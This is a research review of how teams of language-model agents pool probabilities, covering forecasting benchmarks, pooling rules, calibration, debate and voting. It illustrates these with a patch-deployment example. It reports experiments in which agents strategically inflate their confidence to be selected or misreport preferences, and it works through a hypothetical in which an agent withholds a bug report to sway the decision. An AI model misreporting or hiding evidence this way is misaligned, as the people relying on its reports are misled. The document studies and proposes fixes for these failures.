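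Another test used groups of six language-model agents, made up of Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro models. The system selected the two contributions with the highest reported confidence. When the agents benefited only from being selected, they raised their reports by an average of 0.218 compared with a neutral request for their confidence, and 95.8% of the agents that could cross the selection cutoff by exaggerating did so. Adding a Brier score reduced the average increase to 0.070, but 51.6% still crossed the cutoff.

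In a separate test, agents could look up the expected payoff of each possible report. With the same mix of selection benefit and Brier score, 75.3% crossed the cutoff. This fell to 2.1% when the system cancelled the benefit of selection, leaving only the score, and to 0.8% when it also deducted from agents' payoffs the value lost by those they displaced.

Cancelling the benefit makes sense for agents competing for attention or computing time, but A and B benefit from the patch succeeding, so cancelling that benefit would remove their stake in the shared goal. A team could instead get its forecasts from agents that care only about their scores, and leave the decision to another agent. The team would also need to learn whether the patches it didn't deploy were safe. Zhou and colleagues' method checks a random sample of all candidates and gives each checked forecast more weight. Checking one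 in ten and multiplying the scores by ten leaves the expected score unchanged but makes individual scores much more variable.

Other experiments have found that language models misreport strategically. In *The Confidence Game* (2026), an agent that knew its true chance of success reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks where that chance was low. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) found that models often got better partners by misreporting their preferences under one matching procedure, but often hurt themselves by doing so under another.

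None of these experiments gave the agents a common goal. Apparently no one has tested whether language models exaggerate to steer a decision towards an outcome they all want, although there may be a recent study not covered here. A direct test would give two agents the same payoff but different evidence, then compare the probabilities they report privately with those they report when the average determines the decision. It should also check whether each agent learns from the other's probability, since this determines whether exaggerating would be a contest to control the average or a way to correct for flaws in the averaging rule.

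### Running another test

Agents that distrust each other's credences may still agree to settle their disagreement by gathering more evidence. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) considers two agents, A and B, who have different priors but agree on how reliable a new piece of evidence is. If there are only two possible states of the world, A expects the evidence to move B's credence towards A's prior on average, and expects more informative evidence to move it further. B expects the same of A's credence.

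Suppose A and B disagree about the patch because they have different priors, and a new test would be right 90% of the time whether the patch is safe or faulty.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Credence now | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Credence if the test passes | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Credence if the test fails | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Credence the other agent expects it to have, on average | 0.79 | 0.78 |

B expects A to rise from 0.70 to 0.79, and A expects B to fall from 0.85 to 0.78. They can't both be right, but both want to run the test. Compared with what each would do without it, A values the test at 0.51 and B at 0.46. The test would also end their dispute about the decision, because both would deploy after a pass and wait after a failure, even though a failure would widen the gap between their credences slightly, from 0.15 to 0.18.

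An agent may have a reason to withhold evidence it already has. Suppose B's 0.85 already takes account of a minor bug report that A hasn't read. Telling A about it would lower A's credence and pull the average further from the 0.85 that B wants, so B has a reason to keep quiet. Agents may also share less when sharing takes effort. Kartik and colleagues study senders who each want to influence a decision maker's credence. They find that when disclosure takes effort, each sender discloses less if the others are more informative, and an extra sender can leave the decision maker worse off. Software teams can reduce both problems by automatically recording every test an agent runs and every document it opens, so that nobody has to rely on B to mention the bug report.

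## What forecasting records show about combining probabilities

Researchers can use records of past forecasts to compare rules for combining probabilities without knowing what evidence the forecasters had. Once the outcomes are known, researchers can apply each rule to the same probabilities and see which would have scored best.

These studies don't show how agents would behave if their reports drove a decision. The forecasters had no patch to push through, so they had no reason to exaggerate as B did. A better score also doesn't always mean a better decision. If a patch is faulty, a rule that gave it 0.20 has a squared error of 0.04 and a rule that gave it 0.30 has a squared error of 0.09, but the team would have waited in either case.

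### From human crowds to language models

Much of the practical advice about pooling comes from tournaments that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, funded between 2011 and 2015. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, averaged its volunteers' forecasts, gave more weight to people with good records and moved the result closer to 0 or 1, which is called extremizing. Its best volunteers became known as superforecasters.

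ForecastBench, a benchmark that collects questions about future events and scores the answers when the events resolve, has surveyed superforecasters and the general public. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) compares the median and mean of those forecasts on 498 questions. The public gave about 49 forecasts per question, and their median did better than their mean, with a Brier score of 0.145 against 0.159. The superforecasters gave about eight per question, and their median scored 0.111 against 0.112 for their mean. The median is less sensitive to wild guesses, which may be why it helped the public more. Alur and colleagues also found that the superforecasters would have scored best with their log-odds multiplied by 1.72, but they needed the outcomes to find that number.

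*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) describes an early test of the same idea with language models, published by Schoenegger and colleagues in 2024. The median forecast of 12 models was statistically indistinguishable from that of 925 people. The test used only 31 questions, so it could have missed even a fairly large difference.

### How much correlated errors cost

Averaging helps only if the forecasts differ. For squared error there is an exact formula, which Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, use to explain their results:

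error of the average = average error − average squared distance from the average

The linear pool scores 0.0056 better than the two agents do on average because A's forecast of 0.70 and B's of 0.85 each differ from their average by 0.075, whereas pooling ten identical forecasts would not improve the score.

Language models often make similar errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, and subtracted the outcome (0 or 1) from each forecast to get its error. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77. Spiro cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, but it comes from an earlier paper, not the same questions.

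If n forecasters are equally accurate and the errors of every pair have a correlation of r, averaging them reduces the squared error as much as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

forecasters with independent errors. By this measure, Spiro's three models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Adding more models of the same kind could never raise the figure above 1.3.

This measure underestimates rules other than averaging. Suppose A and B start at 0.5 and run their independent tests on many patches. They share no evidence beyond the prior, but their errors still have a correlation of 0.65 because both forecasts are too low whenever the patch is safe and too high whenever it is faulty.

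| | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| A alone | 0.210 |
| B alone | 0.128 |
| Average of A and B | 0.138 |
| A's and B's odds multiplied | 0.116 |

Averaging does worse than using B's probability alone, while multiplying the odds does better than either agent. A high error correlation therefore limits what averaging can achieve, but it doesn't prove that the agents have the same evidence. It is more useful to check whether their probabilities are correlated among safe patches alone and among faulty patches alone. For A and B, the correlation within each group is zero. Spiro's models learned from much of the same text, so their correlation within each group is probably well above zero, but the figure of 0.77 doesn't show how far above.

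Overlapping evidence and shared mistakes limit how well any rule for combining probabilities can work. All three of Spiro's models overstated the probability of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Averaging can't remove an error that every model makes, and extremizing would often make it worse. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) finds a similar pattern among ten language-model agents trading in a simulated market. All ten agents were right, or all ten were wrong, about a question much more often than if their errors had been independent.

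### Choosing which models to combine

Aitchison and colleagues asked which models a team should use if it can get only five forecasts per question. They used 113 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament and five models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b with extra training on other forecasting questions. Their scoring scale gives 0 points for always answering 50% and 100 points for perfect foresight.

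The researchers scored every way of dividing five forecasts among the models, with no more than three from any one model. The best team took two from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. They then excluded each model in turn and found the best team without it. Excluding Grok 4 worsened the best score by about 1.7 points, and excluding the specially trained model worsened it by about 0.6. Excluding either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro worsened it by less than 0.1.

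Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own, but its forecasts were less like the others'. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave such similar forecasts that either could replace the other, although a team might still need at least one of them. Combining these two gained at most 0.6 points over the better one alone, while adding the specially trained model gained about 2.7 points.

The researchers chose the best team and measured its advantage on the same 113 questions, so the 1.7-point difference could partly be luck, and they give no confidence intervals. They also gathered the background research for each question in advance, which may have made the models' forecasts more alike than if each model had done its own searches.

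A model that disagrees with the others is useful only if it is reasonably accurate. *TimeSeek* (2026) compared several models' errors with those of prediction markets. Intellect-3's errors had the least in common with the markets', but it did badly on questions where the market probability was close to 50%. All the best combinations included Claude, and the paper concludes that the quality of the individual models still matters more than any gain from combining them.

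The mix of models may also matter when agents talk before answering. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports that discussion improved accuracy in groups of different models but not in groups of copies of the same model.

### Weights learned from past questions

A team with a forecasting record can use it to decide how much weight to give each member's forecast. Douven tried this with 15 models and questions from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. The models answered from their training, without internet access. Douven fitted two rules for combining the forecasts to 160 older questions and tested them on 94 that resolved after every model's training data ended. The rules were a logistic regression, which adds up the weighted forecasts and converts the total to a probability, and a small neural network.

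| Rule | Brier score on the 94 questions |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.241 |
| Always answering 0.5 | 0.250 |
| Neural network | 0.264 |
| Simple average | 0.313 |
| Median | 0.343 |

Averaging the models' log-odds did even worse than taking the median. Both learned rules beat every individual model, but only the logistic regression did better than always answering 0.5, and the margin was small.

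Douven argues that the learned rules succeeded by exploiting differences between the models' errors. The logistic regression tended to give larger weights to models whose errors were more independent, though with only 15 models, the correlation of 0.48 falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The weights had almost no relation to accuracy. Nine of the models had negative weights, so a high forecast from any of them lowered the group's probability.

 

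The learned rules were cautious, which may be more important. A formula that Douven extracted from the neural network uses only the difference between Gemini Pro's and Claude Haiku's forecasts, and can never return a probability below 0.27 or above 0.73. It still scored 0.243, almost as well as the logistic regression. The logistic regression beat the simple average on only 46 of the 94 questions, so it must have won mainly by avoiding large errors. When models are overconfident and know little about the questions, almost any rule that pulls their forecasts towards 0.5 will score well.

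Douven also shows how a team can misjudge which models to trust when it relies on past accuracy. Some of the older questions had resolved before the newer models finished training, so those models may have learned the answers in training. On the first set of 208 questions, the average of the small models that Douven ran locally had a Brier score 36% worse than the average of the large commercial ones. On the 94 later questions, the gap was 9%, and Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second place to ninth. A team that sets weights by past accuracy should use only questions that resolved after the models' training data ended.

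### Pairs that beat a stronger model

*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examines whether two weaker models can match a stronger one. It uses ForecastBench forecasts from 70 language models. The models hadn't all answered the same questions, so the researchers formed 16 overlapping groups of 7 to 18 models. The models in each group had answered more than 1,000 questions in common, counting the parts of compound questions separately.

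They split each group's questions into halves, one for fitting the weights and one for testing. The strongest model was the one with the lowest Brier score on the test half. They then tried all 1,121 pairs of the remaining models.

Peng and colleagues compared two learned pools with fixed rules, including two rules that Arieli and colleagues designed for teams that know little about the evidence. The learned linear pool multiplies each model's probability by a fitted weight and adds the results. The weights can't be negative, but they needn't sum to 1. The learned log-odds pool does the same with log-odds.

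| Rule | Groups in which some pair matched or beat the strongest model (of 16) | Share of all pairs that did so | Share of pairs that did at least as well as both members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned linear pool | 11 | 28% | 96% |
| Learned log-odds pool | 8 | 7% | 91% |
| Simple average | 8 | 6% | 66% |
| Average log-odds | 8 | 5% | 61% |
| More weight to forecasts near 0 or 1 | 10 | 4% | 59% |
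| Average forecast used as the prior | 5 | 4% | 54% |

With the learned linear pool, every group also had at least one pair of models that scored within 5% of the strongest model. In 15 of the 16 groups, at least one such pair consisted of two models that were both outside that 5% range on their own.

The 11 successes depend on the best pair in each group, which Peng and colleagues picked by its score on the test questions, from as many as 136 pairs. A team choosing a pair in advance wouldn't have those scores, so the 28% success rate across all pairs is a better guide to what it could expect. About 65% of the pairs came within 5% of the strongest model. The researchers also picked the strongest model by its test score, so it benefited somewhat from luck too, but they had at most 18 models to choose from.

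The researchers fitted the weights on one half of the questions and tested them on the other, which is a strength of the study. But they split the questions at random, so parts of one compound question could fall into both halves, and later questions could help set the weights for earlier ones. A stricter test would fit the weights on older questions and apply them to newer ones. The result still held when the researchers required at least 4,000 shared questions, with a successful pair in eight of nine groups.

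Adding more models didn't reliably help. With the learned linear pool, the number of successful groups was 11 with two models, 12 with three, and 11 with four or five. With the learned log-odds pool, it rose from 8 to 11 with the third model and didn't rise further. A larger pool can give an extra model zero weight, so it does at least as well on the questions used for fitting, but it can do worse on new questions because each additional weight can fit noise. The extra models may also have had little to add, as with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

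Only two of the 16 groups had a pair that was both cheaper than the strongest model and at least as accurate. In one group, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large together scored 0.152, compared with 0.180 for Claude 3 Opus, and their combined price for input text was a third of Opus's.

### The AIA Forecaster

Alur and colleagues at the investment firm Bridgewater built a system that combines several runs of one model. Ten agents, normally running on OpenAI's o3, each search the news and estimate a probability. A supervisor agent reads their reasoning, finds where they disagree and runs further searches to settle those points. It then proposes a new probability and rates its confidence in it. The system uses the new probability only if that confidence is high, and otherwise keeps the simple average of the ten estimates. Finally, it multiplies the log-odds by about 1.73, because the model's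 forecasts tend to be too close to 50%.

The researchers tested the parts of this system on the same 498 ForecastBench questions.

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| A single run | 0.1182 to 0.1199 |
| A model picks the best of the ten forecasts | 0.1191 |
| A model merges the ten forecasts | 0.1168 |
| Simple average | 0.1140 |
| Median | 0.1138 |
| Supervisor with its own searches | 0.1125 |
| Superforecasters' median | 0.1110 |
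| Simple average with the final correction | 0.1076 |

Simply asking a model to read the forecasts and merge them worked worse than averaging them, because the model gave too much weight to outliers. Asking it to pick the best forecast did about as well as using a single run. The supervisor did better than the average, but the comparison doesn't show how much its searches contributed, because it also fell back on the average when it was unsure.

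The final correction improved the average by 0.0064, about four times as much as the supervisor did, and brought its score to 0.1076. The published score for the complete system, which includes the supervisor, is the same, so it isn't clear that the supervisor adds anything once the system makes the correction. The difference between 0.1076 and the superforecasters' 0.1110 is not statistically significant.

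The same correction would raise the average for the patch from 0.775 to 0.89, and the team would deploy it. The earlier warning against extremizing concerned one model answering the same prompt ten times, whereas Alur and colleagues' agents ran their own searches and so had partly different evidence. That may be why the correction helped. The researchers also think each forecast is too close to 0.5 to begin with, for example 0.6 when the true probability is 0.85. Applying the correction to single runs would help to tell these two explanations apart.

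Douven's models were overconfident, so multiplying their log-odds by 1.73 would probably have made their forecasts worse. One likely reason for the overconfidence is that the models couldn't search. On 64 live prediction-market questions, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it, a far larger difference than any pooling rule made. A correction fitted to agents with one set of tools may therefore be wrong for the same agents with different tools.

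In *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a model judges each piece of evidence separately. The system removes items that come from the same source, then uses a fixed formula to combine the remaining judgments with a prior. Given the same evidence, this did better on most measures than having the model read everything and produce a forecast.

Sometimes the best addition to a group of models is a different kind of forecaster. On 1,610 harder questions from active prediction markets, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.126 and the market price 0.111 (lower is better). An average that gave the market two thirds of the weight scored 0.106, better than either. This fits with *TimeSeek*, which found correlations of only 0.19 to 0.41 between the sizes of the models' errors and the market's. But on 76 easier questions, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.075, the market 0.097, and a combination of the two 0.079,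 slightly worse than the AIA Forecaster alone.

### Linear or log-odds pooling

With equal weights, the linear pool did slightly better than the log-odds pool in Peng and colleagues' data and clearly better in Douven's. This is expected when models are overconfident, because averaging log-odds gives an extreme forecast more influence. If one model gives 0.99 and another gives 0.50, the linear pool gives 0.745 and the log-odds pool gives 0.91. The choice of pool made little difference for the AIA Forecaster, whose forecasts were too close to 0.5. Extremizing the average probability gave a score of 0.1076, and extremizing the average log-odds gave 0.1085.

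The much larger advantage of Peng and colleagues' learned linear pool seems to come instead from correcting for models that answer "yes" too readily, as Spiro's did. In nine of the 16 groups, the weights of the best pair summed to between 0.66 and 0.80, so when the two models agreed, the pool lowered their probability by at least a fifth. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large had weights of 0.45 and 0.23, so if both gave 0.90, the pool returned 0.61. The five groups with the clearest gains were all among these nine.

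The learned log-odds pool couldn't make this correction. If both models give 0.5, their log-odds are 0, and the pool returns 0.5 whatever the weights are. In the other seven groups, which contained mostly newer models, the linear weights summed to between 0.99 and 1.06. In six of those seven, both learned pools led to the same conclusion about whether any pair could match the strongest model.

The results by subject also fit this explanation. On finance questions, the best pairs' linear weights summed to between 0.54 and 0.82, and 82% of pairs matched or beat the strongest model with the linear pool, compared with 11% with the log-odds pool. On politics questions, the weights summed to between 0.81 and 1.00, and the rates were 22% and 17%. In one finance group, the best pair gave its second model a weight of zero, so it beat the strongest model, 0.201 to 0.247, just by cutting one model's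 probabilities almost in half.

Peng and colleagues checked whether correcting single models could explain their results. They adjusted the log-odds of each weaker model's forecasts with a fitted multiplier and constant. The best adjusted model matched or beat the strongest model in seven groups, but it matched the best pair in only two. Combining models therefore seems to add something beyond the correction. However, they did not adjust the strongest model's forecasts, and a team deciding whether to pay for a second model would want to know how the pair compares with the strongest model after the same adjustment.

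These results also don't support a standard amount of extremizing. When two models agree, the learned log-odds pool multiplies their log-odds by the sum of its weights. For the best pairs, that sum ranged from 0.76 to 1.58, below the AIA Forecaster's 1.73 in every group and below 1 in seven of the 16.

A team with a modest record could start with equal weights and fit just two numbers, a multiplier a and a constant c:

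group log-odds = c + a × average log-odds

The multiplier corrects for underconfident or overconfident forecasts, and the constant corrects for a bias towards "safe" or "faulty". Estimating these two numbers takes much less data than estimating a separate weight for every agent, and the team can check them on its most recent patches before relying on them. Suppose the record gives a multiplier of 1.5 and a constant of −0.5, because the agents are timid but also call too many patches safe. A's and B's average log-odds of 1.29 then become 1.44, which gives a group credence of 0.81, barely enough to deploy, compared with 0.87 using the multiplier alone.

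## Experiments on what AI agents should tell one another

Most of the forecasters in these records never talked to each other, so the records can't show what agents should tell one another. Experiments can help answer that question because researchers control what each agent knows and may send. The language models tested below are all weaker than the best current ones.

### Probabilities or proposed actions

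A team that is short of bandwidth could have each agent send only the action it prefers. Shi and colleagues compared this with sending a probability, using a puzzle called the chained-parity task. The puzzle has a row of hidden bits, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. A sees the odd-numbered bits and B sees the even-numbered ones. The parity S₂ is the product of the first two bits, S₃ is the product of the first three, and so on. In a three-bit version, the probability that the patch is safe would be

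0.5 + 0.20 S₁ + 0.15 S₂ + 0.10 S₃.

For this puzzle, the team only has to say whether the patch is more likely safe or faulty, so the threshold is 0.5. Neither can work out the answer alone, because S₂ and S₃ depend on bits from both agents.

Suppose the bits are +1, −1 and +1. The parities are then +1, −1 and −1, and the probability is 0.45, so the right answer is "faulty".

| Message | If agents send probabilities | If agents send actions |
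|---|---|---|
| A's first | 0.70 | safe |
| B's reply | 0.55 | safe |
| A's second | 0.45 | safe |

A would have started with 0.30 if its first bit had been −1, so B can work out that bit from A's 0.70. B combines it with its own bit and says 0.55. B would have said 0.85 if its own bit had been +1, so A now knows all three bits and says 0.45.

When the agents send actions, A learns nothing from B's reply, because B would say "safe" at either 0.55 or 0.85. A still doesn't know B's bit, so it stays at 0.70 and repeats its message. Shi and colleagues prove that whenever the first weight is larger than the second, every action message repeats the first bit, however long the conversation. With these three weights, the team picks the less likely answer whenever the second bit is −1 and the third is +1, which happens a quarter of the time. The two answers are almost equally likely in those cases,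 so the team is still right 70% of the time, compared with 72.5% if it always picked the likelier answer.

When agents share probabilities, each speaker can recover all the earlier parities from the last number it heard and then add the next term. The later terms average out to zero because each contains a bit the speaker hasn't seen. Each message lowers the expected squared error by the square of the new term's weight, so the error falls from 0.21 after the first message to 0.19 and then 0.18. When Shi and colleagues trained small neural networks on a 30-bit version, the errors with probability messages followed the predictions over five rounds, while those with action messages stopped improving.

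The proof requires every possible history to produce a different probability, so the probability in effect encodes all the bits so far. If the first weight were 0.25 and each later weight were half the one before, rounding to the nearest percent could lose information from the seventh bit on. Sending preferred actions fails here because different evidence can favour the same action. One-bit messages are long enough, since the agents could do just as well by sending their bits instead.

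### Two distortions and a correction

Real agents may not report their credences accurately. Shi and colleagues model two kinds of distortion with one formula:

report = 0.5 + c × (credence − 0.5) + λ × (previous report − 0.5)

An agent exaggerates its confidence if c is above 1 and understates it if c is below 1. λ measures how far the previous speaker's report pulls the agent's own, regardless of evidence. If A has said 0.70 and B's credence is 0.55, B says 0.65 when λ is 0.5.

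Even a simple distortion can reverse the meaning of a message. If B halves its credence's distance from 0.5, it reports 0.85 as 0.675. A knows that an accurate report would be either 0.55 or 0.85, so it assumes B meant 0.55, the closer value, and gets B's bit wrong.

To correct the reports, the team collects past conversations for which it knows the right answers. Using a proper scoring rule, it fits a function that predicts the answer from the current report and the previous one. It then sends the function's output instead of the raw report. The function includes the previous report because the size of the pull depends on it. Given enough data and a flexible enough function, this recovers the agent's exact credence for any positive c and any λ. The corrected reports also satisfy conversation calibration, the condition that Collina and colleagues use to guarantee agreement. But the method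 works only if the agent distorts its reports consistently, so a new model or prompt might require a new correction.

### Solving a maze together

In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) devised a more natural test. Two agents each get a map of the same 6 × 6 maze with about half the cells hidden, and together the two maps show the whole maze. The agents can write whatever they like, but they must agree on every move. The researchers tested 32 models, including GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.

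About half the models solved nearly every maze when working alone with the full map. Around a third did significantly worse when given the same information split into two half-maps. Almost all did worse when paired with a copy of themselves, with one half-map each. For most models, then, the main difficulty was the conversation rather than combining the half-maps.

Some teams failed because they never agreed on what their words meant. In one conversation between two copies of Grok 3, one gave coordinates as row and column while the other read them as column and row. OpenAI's o3 avoided this by defining a coordinate system in its first message. When o3 worked with the weaker GPT-4.1-mini, the pair scored 0.77 if o3 spoke first and 0.62 if GPT-4.1-mini did, where 1 means reaching the goal. A single opening message from o3 also helped two weaker agents considerably, but bringing o3 in later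 helped less. A and B would have the same problem if one reported the probability that the patch is safe and the other read it as the probability that the patch is faulty.

These models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models don't seem to have eliminated the problem, since Park and colleagues still found a large gap between teams and single agents in 2026.

Shi and colleagues used similar mazes to compare types of message. Their agents exchanged four messages before each move, and one wrong move ended the attempt. With small networks trained on the task, success rose from round to round when the agents sent probabilities for the four directions, but not when they sent only their preferred move. Adding both distortions made success collapse, but a correction that used the current and previous reports recovered nearly all of the lost success.

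The researchers then tried GPT-5, the older GPT-4.1-mini, and the mini and nano versions of GPT-5.4, with ten attempts at each of 30 mazes. OpenAI's GPT-6 models have since surpassed all four.

| What the agents sent | Result |
|---|---|
| Stated probabilities | Slightly better than sending moves for GPT-4.1-mini, no better or worse for the other three |
| Stated probabilities after correction | At least twice the success rate of uncorrected ones after four rounds, for all four models |
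| Frequencies from ten sampled answers | About as good as corrected probabilities for GPT-4.1-mini, no better than uncorrected ones for GPT-5.4-nano |
| The whole response, with reasoning | Almost no mazes solved by either model tested (GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano) |

The mazes ran from the top left to the bottom right, so the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. The researchers tried a crude rule that replaced any report favouring up or left with equal probabilities for down and right. It worked about as well as the fitted correction for GPT-5.4-nano, and slightly less well for GPT-5. Much of the correction's benefit, at least for the smaller model, therefore came from supplying a base rate that the model had missed rather than from better communication.

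The poor result for whole responses is surprising, because GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% of the mazes when it had the full map. But the prompt told the models to hurry, and each agent saw only the other's latest response. Agents with more time and the full conversation might make better use of each other's reasoning.

### Facts that nobody thinks to share

Agents can also fail because none of them realises that a fact is important. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) studied this with hidden profiles, a kind of task from social psychology. In these tasks, the facts that everyone has favour a wrong option, and the group can identify the right one only if members share what each alone knows.

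In one task, four agents choose where to evacuate people. They all know that West City has hotels with supplies, that East Town has shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent also has one private fact:

- The river is just below the bridge to West City.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town.
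- A large fire is blocking the supply truck.

Together these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, leaving the driveway to North Hill. No single fact is decisive, so the agents' initial probabilities would probably favour the wrong towns, and pooling those probabilities would be unlikely to help.

The researchers first compared people with GPT-4.1 on three such tasks.

| Correct choices | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts from the start |
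|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

They then built HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 tasks, and used it to test 15 models from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama families. Teams with divided information were right 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. The agents could use a private fact once someone mentioned it, but they rarely asked what the others knew. Larger groups did worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro did better than most, but neither a model's size nor its accuracy when working alone reliably predicted how well its teams did.

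These figures don't show how often real teams fail in this way. GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the tasks, and the researchers kept only those that its agents usually solved with all the facts and usually failed without them. The agents also didn't know that their information differed. A software team can avoid that problem by telling each agent which files and tests the others have seen. Changing the prompts didn't remove the failures in the experiment, but a simple discussion structure improved results substantially.

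Agents may also give too much weight to facts that many of them hold, which is a form of double counting. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026) found this in its model of group decisions, where labels showing who held each fact were enough to produce the effect.

*Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) uses a controller to draw out agents' private facts. After each message, every agent reports its probabilities, and the controller chooses what to ask for next. To challenge the leading answer or clarify a disagreement, it calls on the agent whose probabilities are furthest from the average. To get new evidence, it calls on the agent that has spoken least. Across 12 models, this method was more accurate than fixed turns or free discussion, and sometimes better than giving every agent all the facts.

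The system also has a statistical guarantee, which limits how much worse the controller's choice can be than the best available one. Choices are judged by a score that rises with new evidence and falls with uncertainty, disagreement and repetition. The guarantee doesn't cover the team's final answer, which could be wrong even when the score is high.

### Debate or a simple vote

Many AI teams answer questions by debate. Each agent answers the same question, reads the others' answers and revises its own, usually for several rounds, and the team then takes a majority vote. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tested how much debate improves on voting alone. They used five copies of a small model, either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama 3.1-8B, on seven benchmarks.

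| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Majority vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Best of nine debate formats | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Five rounds in which every agent reads every answer | 70.5% | 67.6% |

With Qwen, voting beat the best debate format overall because of arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and debate 76%. Their average scores on the other six benchmarks were almost equal. With Llama, voting beat the best debate format on six of the seven benchmarks. With the larger Qwen2.5-32B, the two methods were about equal on both benchmarks tested. All three models are weak by current standards, and stronger ones may be better at debate.

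Choi and colleagues explain the results with a model in which each agent has an urn of coloured balls, one colour for each answer. An agent draws its answer at random from its urn, then adds a ball of the matching colour for every answer it reads. If 60% of the balls in every urn represent the right answer, then on average 60% of the added balls will too. Debate can move this share up or down by chance, but its expected value stays the same, which makes the process a martingale. In the experiments, the average accuracy of individual agents did stay roughly flat from round to round.

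In the urn model, agents count answers without weighing the reasons for them, and no agent has private evidence. It therefore doesn't apply to A and B, who have run different tests. When agents learn from real evidence, their average credence in the right answer should rise.

Other results suggest that how voting compares with consensus or debate depends on the task and the mix of models. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) found that voting improved results by 13.2% on reasoning tasks, while requiring consensus improved them by 2.8% on knowledge tasks. In *Multi-agent decision making* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), five different models scored 62% on formal logic with a majority vote and 71% after two rounds of debate. Most of that advantage disappeared when the vote took the most common answer from five samples per model, which also scored 71%.

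### Multiplying probabilities in a language-model team

A majority vote ignores how confident each agent is. Zhang and colleagues use David Blackwell's theory of information to argue for using the full probabilities. In that theory, one source is at least as informative as another if you could reproduce the second by adding noise to the first or discarding part of it. Anyone with a decision to make then does at least as well with the first source, whatever the payoffs. The result of a vote or debate depends only on what the agents know, so it can't be more informative than all their evidence together.

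This is correct, but it doesn't show that any formula is better than voting, because a formula's result is also less informative than the evidence. Zhang and colleagues multiply the agents' probabilities, which is the multiplicative pool with a uniform prior. This method is exact only if the agents' private information is independent given the right answer. They acknowledge that models with overlapping training data violate this assumption, which makes the pooled probabilities overconfident.

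The experiments tested the formula with Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Falcon-H1-7B and Gemma-2-9B. To estimate each model's probabilities, the researchers sampled five written answers, used another model to compare them with the available options, and calibrated the results.

| Accuracy | Majority vote | Best of 12 debate formats | Geometric pool with learned weights | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
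| Professional medicine | 84.9% | 87.5% | 85.7% | 87.9% |
| Formal logic | 61.9% | 71.4% | 72.0% | 73.7% |
| Sentence completion | 80.3% | 84.0% | 78.3% | 84.3% |
| Common sense | 85.3% | 86.3% | 86.7% | 88.0% |
| Human preferences | 56.3% | 58.7% | 53.7% | 59.0% |
| Medical entrance exam | 61.7% | 62.7% | 63.2% | 64.7% |

The product did best on all six benchmarks and beat Ai and colleagues' inverted rule. On three benchmarks, its lead over the best debate was less than half a point, well within the variation between runs. Calibration was essential, since multiplying uncalibrated scores brought only marginal gains. The product also beat other methods in a test with three larger models of 27 to 34 billion parameters, although today's leading models are much stronger.

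These results don't show that multiplying gives the right probability. A geometric pool with equal weights is a rescaled root of the product, so it always ranks the answers in the same order and would have had exactly the same accuracy. The team therefore can't use accuracy alone to decide which pool's probability to trust. For the patch, the geometric pool gives 0.784 and multiplying gives 0.93, and the team deploys only with the second.

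Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, did test the probabilities themselves. They used 14 open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, all weaker than the current leaders, in 30 pairings. Each agent gave an answer and a confidence, read the other's reasoning, and answered again. The system kept the second answer only if the agent's confidence had risen by more than a fitted amount. It then combined the two agents' confidence:

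- If they agreed, it added their log-odds. Two agents that both say "safe", with confidence of 0.70 and 0.85, give 0.93.
- If they disagreed, it chose the more confident agent's answer and subtracted the log-odds. If A says "faulty" with 0.70 and B says "safe" with 0.85, the result is "safe" with 0.71.

Both formulas assume independent evidence, which is unlikely when the agents have just read each other's reasoning. The researchers therefore multiplied the combined log-odds by a discount factor fitted to past answers. In 118 of 120 cases, the best factor was below 1, and the median was 0.65. Applying the discount roughly halved the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 0.100 to 0.055 with one way of measuring confidence and from 0.112 to 0.063 with the other.

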